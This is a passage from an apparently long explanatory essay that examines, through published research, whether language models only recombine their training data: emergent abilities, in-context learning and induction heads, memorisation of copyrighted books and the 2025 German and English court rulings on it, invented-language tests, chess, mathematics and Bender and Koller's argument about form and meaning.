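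Something can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. Water freezes suddenly, for example, but predictably, at a known temperature. Othello-GPT developed an internal representation of the board without any increase in size, so it may be emergent in the third sense only. Krakauer and colleagues consider it a possible case but have doubts, partly because they think the evidence is weak that the network uses this representation to choose moves. Their doubts seem too cautious, since editing the representation reliably changed the predicted moves.

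They are more convincing when they warn against inferring a new organisation from a jump in test scores. A program that needs all its parts to work will also improve suddenly when someone adds the last one.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. The table shows this chance for five-token answers.

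| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will probably get none right on a test of 100 questions, so it will seem unable to do the task.

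Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three digits and each digit was one token, these scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%, which rise much more steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with size, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in image classifiers by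 giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

This is a convincing explanation of the jumps in arithmetic, although the errors in an answer are not really independent. It doesn't make the abilities less real. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four of its five digits right, so accuracy on whole answers may well be the score that matters. Wei and colleagues had also checked the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what size accuracy would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported abilities are mirages, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

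### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared abilities with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and school arithmetic problems, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

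A model with a loss of 2.2 gives the actual next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 11%, compared with about 14% at a loss of 2.0. This small change gives no sign that exam results are about to improve.

On the exam questions, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they measured the probability of the correct option, which can change gradually. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. This score started to improve before the threshold, but a better score doesn't always indicate more knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that can't tell which option is right scores 1.5 on average if it is completely confident in a random one, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to argue that another model family's jumps on multiple-choice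 tests were artificial, so that part of their case is weaker than the part about arithmetic.

Chance in training also produces jumps. Every network starts from random parameters, and researchers usually train only one at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers hundreds of times on sums with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Suppose it was 10% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at the one after that. A researcher who trained one network at each size would have an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, and the jump would be equally likely to come at the second size or the third.

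Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. They reset some of its final parameters in 80 random ways, then trained each copy on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large consistently scored about 25% or higher. The split also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. But much of the difference between the two groups came from the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

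A network can also have too few layers to do a task. In the addition experiments, one-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers.

### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues give GPT-3 a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was". The model's most probable next word is "Polish". Its parameters don't change, so anything it learns from the examples must be in its activations.

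In-context learning may account for many other abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks. Most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model can predict a document better if it works out what kind of document it is. It can do the same with a prompt:

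*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | task, prompt) × *P*(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over possible tasks. Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 1% to the task of listing nationalities, and each example is ten times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. The task's probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three.

A prompt isn't quite like a document, because it strings together unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues study an idealised setting in which a hidden Markov model generates each document and the task sets its transition probabilities. They prove that, given enough examples, the correct task still becomes the most probable if each example provides more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure.

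They then trained networks on artificial text generated from five such tasks. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned from prompts and did better with more examples. In-context learning did not develop when all the training text came from a single task, or when the text contained every possible pair of tokens in random order. The training objective was the same each time, so the ability depended on the structure of the data.

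### A circuit that copies

Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't specify how a network carries out the inference. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the context. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

This takes two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so "sat" records that it follows "cat". Then, when the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head finds the token that followed "cat" before and copies it. The rule works even for random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a stored table of word sequences. A one-layer transformer can't form this circuit because the second step needs the result of the first.

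Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In transformers with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when the heads could form, the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

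The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters as they predicted artificial sequences. The two smaller models then did no better than chance, and the largest became much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

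Literal copying can't complete the prompt about Marie Curie, since the word "Polish" doesn't appear in it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. This could lead the model to predict a nationality, but another part of the network would have to supply "Polish".

### A learned algorithm

A transformer might also learn a general method for fitting a rule to examples, and run it on the prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the model has to say what goes with 3. It could assume that the output is *w* times the input, start with *w* = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. With a step size of 0.2, the new *w* is 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, which predicts 6. The same prediction can be written as

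0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

This is a sum of the earlier outputs, 2 and 4, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. Attention also computes weighted sums over earlier tokens, so a transformer is well suited to this calculation. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work in which trained in-context learners closely matched the predictions of gradient descent.

Bayesian inference can be compatible with copying and gradient descent, because it describes what the answers should be, while the other two are ways of producing answers. For some tasks, such as fitting a line to noisy points, a standard fitting algorithm can give exactly the Bayesian answer, so the match with gradient descent doesn't refute the Bayesian account. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers need cases where they make different predictions.

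One such test checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model has seen some flips of a coin and gives heads a probability of 60%. If it generates another flip and adds it to the context, its estimate might rise to 64% after heads or fall to 54% after tails. Weighted by the probability of each flip, the new estimates average 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 54%, or 60%, the same as the original. Bayesian predictions must average out this way, a requirement called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* cites a 2024 study that found language models violate it, so their in-context learning can't be exactly Bayesian, at least on that kind of data.

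If the examples are independent, their order should also make no difference. But when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, their transformer's accuracy varied by 10% to 40%.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are less clear. Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on tasks absent from its training, as the Bayesian account predicts for a model that gives those tasks no initial probability. But the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled kinds of mathematical function they had not seen in training. Those transformers may have given some probability to a much wider range of tasks or learned a general fitting method.

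The theory also does not cover differences between networks, because it assumes a model that fits the training distribution perfectly. In one of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new text and answered 85% of prompts correctly. An LSTM with a quarter as many parameters had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 96% correctly.

### What an average loss hides

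Networks with almost the same loss can differ this much because the loss is an average over all tokens, and prompts full of examples are rare in the training text. Suppose one token in 100,000 completes a sum, and a model's probability for the correct token rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.00002. A slight improvement on common words would lower the average more.

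A smooth loss curve may also be made up of many small drops. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer to predict 16 bits, each determined by three of 16 earlier bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned which earlier bits determined another output bit. If training on ordinary text involves thousands of such drops, each with a tiny effect on the average loss, the overall curve could look smooth even though each ability appeared suddenly.

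Baherwani and colleagues found abilities that appeared suddenly in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one saved copy to the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never made it. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

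The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the network from just before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier network had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Two of the patterns were those of an induction circuit, in which one head looks at the previous token and another copies. This is good evidence of a new internal organisation, although the tasks were simple and the models were tiny by current standards.

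Theorists can sometimes work out when such a circuit will form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. They needed a specific task and architecture to get this result and could not have derived it from the loss alone.

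### Predicting abilities in 2026

Forecasts of a model's abilities work best when little changes except scale. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), in controlled studies test scores often follow simple curves as computation increases, but these trends frequently break in realistic settings. One reason is post-training, which can produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of computation.

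The way people use a model can also change the trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. It states that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Progress on some tests has been fast. By February 2026, leading models had outscored PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and some extrapolations suggested research-level performance in specialised sciences within a few years.

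*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes checking whether a claimed jump persists when the scoring method, test questions or prompt change, and whether researchers can identify a mechanism behind it. Induction heads do well by this standard because the jump appears in a continuous measure and the mechanism is known in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. Early claims of jumps in arithmetic ability do poorly because the jumps disappear when the scoring method changes.

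The probabilistic description still holds. A Pythia model that fails the repetition task and one that solves it both assign probabilities to the next token, and both learned them from the same text with the same objective. Because the description fits both models equally well, it can't be used to identify which one has the ability. It would not have helped predict that PaLM would succeed at Word in Context, and it doesn't imply that further scaling will produce any particular ability.

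## Copied and new outputs

The sceptic assumes that a system fitted to data can only recombine what the data contain. Copying is the simplest way to do that, and researchers can measure how often models copy.

### How probable a copy is

Since a language model gives every text some probability, verbatim memorisation is a matter of degree. To measure it, researchers give a model the start of a passage and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of the original continuation. If 50 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each, the model will reproduce all of them about 61% of the time. That figure falls to about 0.5% if each token has a probability of 0.9, and to about 10<sup>−15</sup> if each has a probability of 0.5.

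*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books by 14 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked half of the books at random and half by hand, including bestsellers and works by authors who had sued Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting at roughly every tenth character, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce the other 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, equivalent to about 87% per token.

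The table shows how much of a book lies within passages that a model reproduces with at least the stated probability. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
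| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books, so a text can be in the training data without being memorised. Most of the 200 books were like *Sandman Slim*, with little of the text memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised almost the whole of George Orwell's *1984*.

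A high probability could also mean that a passage is easy to guess, so Cooper and colleagues ran two checks. They tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on one Books3 title. The only passages above the threshold were famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 10<sup>−16</sup>. Ordinary prose is evidently very hard to guess word for word, so memorisation is the only plausible explanation for the high probabilities.

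Using beam search, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a near-exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. Beam search often produces repetitive text, but here the most probable text was the book. The copy scored 0.992 on a measure of word-for-word similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

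Their figures are a lower bound because a longer prompt can reveal more. They could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The method also counts only exact wording, so it would miss uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which Lin argues are more common problems than verbatim copying.

Nobody fully understands why models memorise some passages and not others. Repetition in the training data can't be the only cause, though it helps explain why popular books and famous quotations dominate the memorised text. *The Alchemist* was in the random half of the sample, and Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of it from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% and 6% from two models of similar size by other developers.

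Image models also copy their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. They found near-copies of about 100 training images, a tiny share even though they had chosen the images most likely to be memorised. Researchers have also extracted training text from commercial chatbots, whose parameters are not public.

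### Prediction and compression

A memorised passage must be stored in the parameters in some form, but the parameters cannot hold the whole training corpus. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters hold about 1.1 trillion bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training text.

If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, the sender can encode a text in about −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(text) bits. The sender cuts a line from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the possible first tokens. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first token, cuts it in proportion to the probabilities of the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The length of the last piece is the probability of the whole text, and the sender transmits just enough binary digits to identify a point inside it. The receiver uses the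 model to make the same cuts and recovers the text exactly.

The cost of 50 tokens depends on how well the model predicts them:

| Probability of each token | Bits for 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 in 50,000 (no prediction at all) | 780 |

Apart from a change of units, the training loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a token of the corpus using the model's probabilities. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

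The writer Ted Chiang used a related idea in his 2023 *New Yorker* essay "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web". JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, and the software that displays them fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT had kept the gist of the web but lost the exact wording, and that its false statements were like the flaws in an over-compressed picture. Lin points out that people have since turned this analogy into a general account of what language models are.

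The analogy correctly implies that the parameters can't hold most of the training text. It also fits arbitrary facts that appear only once in the data, because a model that has lost the detail may generate something plausible instead. But the loss is very uneven. Llama 3.1 70B contains a nearly perfect copy of one novel and hardly any of the wording of another.

A JPEG file also contains everything needed to display its one picture, whereas a language model usually needs further information to reproduce a particular text. If a passage takes 50 bits to encode using the model, those bits have to come from outside the model. If it takes less than one bit, the prompt and the model already contain nearly all of it. The number of bits is a useful measure of how much of a passage the model can supply, but a low number doesn't prove memorisation. A list of the numbers from one to fifty, for example,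 takes few bits because it follows a rule.

The analogy fails most clearly for new data. A compressed copy of the web doesn't help compress a new photograph, but a language model can compress text written after its training. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to about 43% of their original size. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to about 59%. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the savings, but they show that the model had learned regularities that extend beyond its training text.

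Chiang recognised that understanding can improve compression. A table of every possible sum of two three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries, while a short procedure for addition takes far less space. A tight limit on space therefore favours learning a rule over storing examples, so compression is no reason to expect a model to work only by copying.

### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

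According to Cooper and colleagues, authors in copyright lawsuits tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while developers say the models contain only statistical correlations. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's parameters can be a copy, and appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

In the German case, GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and two versions of the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), whose title refers to unlawful reproduction through memorisation. The lyrics were in the training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, ChatGPT produced altered but recognisable versions without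 searching the web.

OpenAI relied on the probabilistic description in its defence. It argued that the model stores no particular training text and that its parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that the probabilities linking one token to the next don't exist in the model and arise only when it processes a prompt. GEMA used the same description to argue the opposite. It said that once training ends, the network always computes the same probabilities for the same input, and that for memorised lyrics these are often close to 100%. When they are that high, the random draw makes little difference.

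The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) agreed with GEMA that the model contained copies. According to the judgment's headnotes, the lyrics were physically fixed in the parameters, even though nobody could identify a separate record of them, and a prompt could make them perceptible. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the legal exception for text and data mining covered copies made to assemble the training data but not training the model itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and held it liable for damages.

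OpenAI is right about when the probabilities arise, but that doesn't show that the model contains no copy. A compressed music file makes no sound until a player decodes it, yet it still contains a copy of the recording. The relevant question is how much of the text comes from the prompt. A song's title contains very little of the lyrics, so if a prompt that gives only the title returns a long and accurate version, most of the information must have come from the model. The court's reliance on simple prompts therefore makes technical sense.

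In the English case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the photo agency Getty Images sued the company behind Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and it later dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" under British law. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed, finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its parameters are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the British law firm Wiggin, 2025).

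The two courts were answering different questions, so Smith's statement does not directly contradict the Munich ruling. As the law firm William Fry explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its parameters would have infringed copyright, and did not claim that the model stored its pictures. Smith therefore didn't have to decide a dispute over memorised images like the one over lyrics in Munich. Her statement concerned Getty's works and is compatible with the finding of Carlini and colleagues that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some other images.

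Neither ruling was final. In December 2025, in a short judgment also called *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She wrote that no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and that reasonable lawyers could disagree. The law firm Hogan Lovells listed that appeal as pending in May 2026 in its case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its summary of the German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, listed an appeal to Munich's higher regional court as pending in September 2026.

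The measurements don't support a general answer for all works, whatever the appeal courts decide about the law. The same model may contain most of one author's book and almost none of another's, so Cooper and colleagues conclude that copyright claims about memorisation are a poor fit for class actions, in which one case covers many authors.

### What makes a new output interesting

A model can easily produce text that appears nowhere in its training data. If each token carries one bit of entropy on average, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> comparably likely ways to write the next hundred tokens, far more than the number of passages people have ever written. Random letters are also new, and the probabilistic description rules out no output, so the reach premise has to be about which new outputs become likely and whether they are correct or useful.

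### Invented languages

One way to test this is to ask for text that is correct only under rules the model has never seen, and that would be very improbable otherwise. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages with unusual features and gave no examples of correct output. They collected 50 outputs for each set of rules from each of five models: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with written reasoning, Qwen3 without it, OLMo 2 and a Llama 3 base model.

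The first test used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed these pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. In another, it described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely repeated unusual material from its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both conditions. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among letter pairs in the output.

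| Model | No pairs in the prompt, English story | Pairs in the prompt, English story | Pairs in the prompt, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is low because it includes the model's reasoning, which is in English. Excluding that text raises the figure to 62.9%. For four of the five models, there was a clear difference between seeing the pairs and having to use them. For the base model, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

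In the second test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also asked for the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in meaning for every model. This goes against a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The third test was to translate between two invented languages while following about 15 rules at once. For example, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. All five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. That is a weak standard, because a model could beat random strings by repeating pieces of the prompt.

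A harder version of the task required answers made up of characters that did not appear in the prompt, so the models could not copy them from it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally got the answer exactly right. This is the study's best evidence that it did not rely on which characters usually follow one another, because a system that did would have almost no chance of an exact match.

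Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated text. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, although the full training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 are not public.

The study is an early preprint, the first of two planned parts. A copying error made one set of story prompts less varied than intended. The researchers examined only outputs, so they can't say how the models followed the rules. The title also claims more than the results support, because the results refute only what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong version of the stochastic parrot hypothesis, in which a model's behaviour reduces to surface patterns such as which tokens occur together. The base model, the only one without post-training, gave the weakest evidence against it.

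A careful sceptic would also have predicted part of these results. Scores fell sharply when the models could no longer use familiar characters in familiar ways. Similarly, GPT-4 had trouble with ciphers whose answers were improbable. The models could follow new rules, but less reliably as the required output became less like ordinary text.

### Stronger than the players in the data

A model trained to imitate people can also outperform all of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move in records of online chess games. They limited one training set to players rated up to 1,000 and another to players rated up to 1,300. At a very low temperature, both models played at about a 1,500 level. A player with a 500-point lead can expect about 95% of the points in a match, so the first model was far stronger than anyone in its data.

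Decoding explains how a model can play better than the players it learned from. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different for each player. A model that fits their games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If it draws moves in proportion to these probabilities, it does no better than the players. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the best move. The effect is like a vote in which the best move wins because the players' mistakes are all different.

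This works only if the mistakes differ. If all three players preferred the same bad move, it would have a probability of 60%, and a low temperature would make the model play it nearly every time. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang's team attributed to a lack of diversity in the data.

The chess result fits the premise that models recombine their data, but it makes that premise much less significant. Each move may be one that players in the data often make, yet the model makes good moves far more consistently than any of them. Still, voting can't find a good move that hardly anyone in the data would play.

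### New mathematics

Mathematics is a better place to look for results that go beyond the training data, because people can check a proof without knowing how a model found it. Showing that the result is new is harder. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

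OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. A successful check is strong evidence that a proof establishes its formal statement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody has proved it before. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and independent reviewers have had almost no time to examine the work.

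If even a few of the important results prove correct and new, it will be hard to argue that generative models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. These results would be weaker evidence of what text prediction can do on its own, since reward training and tools may have contributed.

The evidence is less favourable for research that can't be checked mechanically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two case studies are too few to establish a general limit, but they are a reason not to assume that success with formal proofs will carry over to research that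 depends on judging which results are worth having.

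## Meaning and understanding

The sceptic concludes that generative models neither reason nor understand. Tests can measure how well a model reasons about particular problems, but people who agree about the scores may still disagree about whether it understands anything. Many who deny that it does rely on Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means.

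### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people use language to convey. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" is to get a window in the room opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, which often takes more than knowing the language. Someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to realise that this means a pose with one hand inside the coat.

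Their argument has three premises:

1. Understanding language means connecting expressions to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone provides too little information to learn the connection.

They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so the argument applies to base models but not to systems with other kinds of training.

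### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

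The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", a reply that has worked before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The story resembles John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in books. Searle assumed the answers would be perfect and argued that there would still be no understanding. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

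Bender and Koller tried two such tests on GPT-2. None of its five answers to the bear question was useful; one was to punch the bear and run to the store. When asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller were wrong to write that this sum was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, got most three-digit additions right the same year.

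The octopus is limited because it has never seen a stick and has read only two people's messages. A base language model hasn't seen a stick either, but it has read survival manuals and physics textbooks. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can instead learn rules for generating suitable replies to new messages, as models did when they wrote in invented languages.

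### How much form reveals

The third premise is the weakest. Bender and Koller defend it by arguing that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without their inputs and outputs, could not learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise them.

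They don't explain why it would need that help. A line stating that `add(3, 5)` should return 8 is text like any other, and a model that can add will predict it better than one that can't. Ordinary writing also contains questions with their answers and reports of what happened when somebody tried something. Text can therefore provide a great deal of evidence about the world even if it consists entirely of form.

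They also point to children, who learn language through interaction. Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German. But television has pictures as well as speech, so this is evidence that children need interaction, not that text lacks information. It also doesn't show that a machine must learn the way a child does.

Some information is missing from form. Othello-GPT learned to track the state of the board from lists of moves, but there are four ways to assign the square names to a physical board set up for play that allow exactly the same games, so no list of moves could show which is right. Pointing out the square called b1 would settle all the other names. Bender and Koller are right that something outside the text has to connect words to what they refer to, but a small amount of outside information may be enough to connect many of them.

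An experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues, reported in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), supports this. They connected an image network to a language model trained only on text. They left both unchanged and trained only a linear map between them, using captioned images. The language model could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. It did best when the image network had learned from captions. A network trained on images alone conveyed properties such as an animal's size about as well, but was worse at conveying which animal it was.

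### Other theories of meaning

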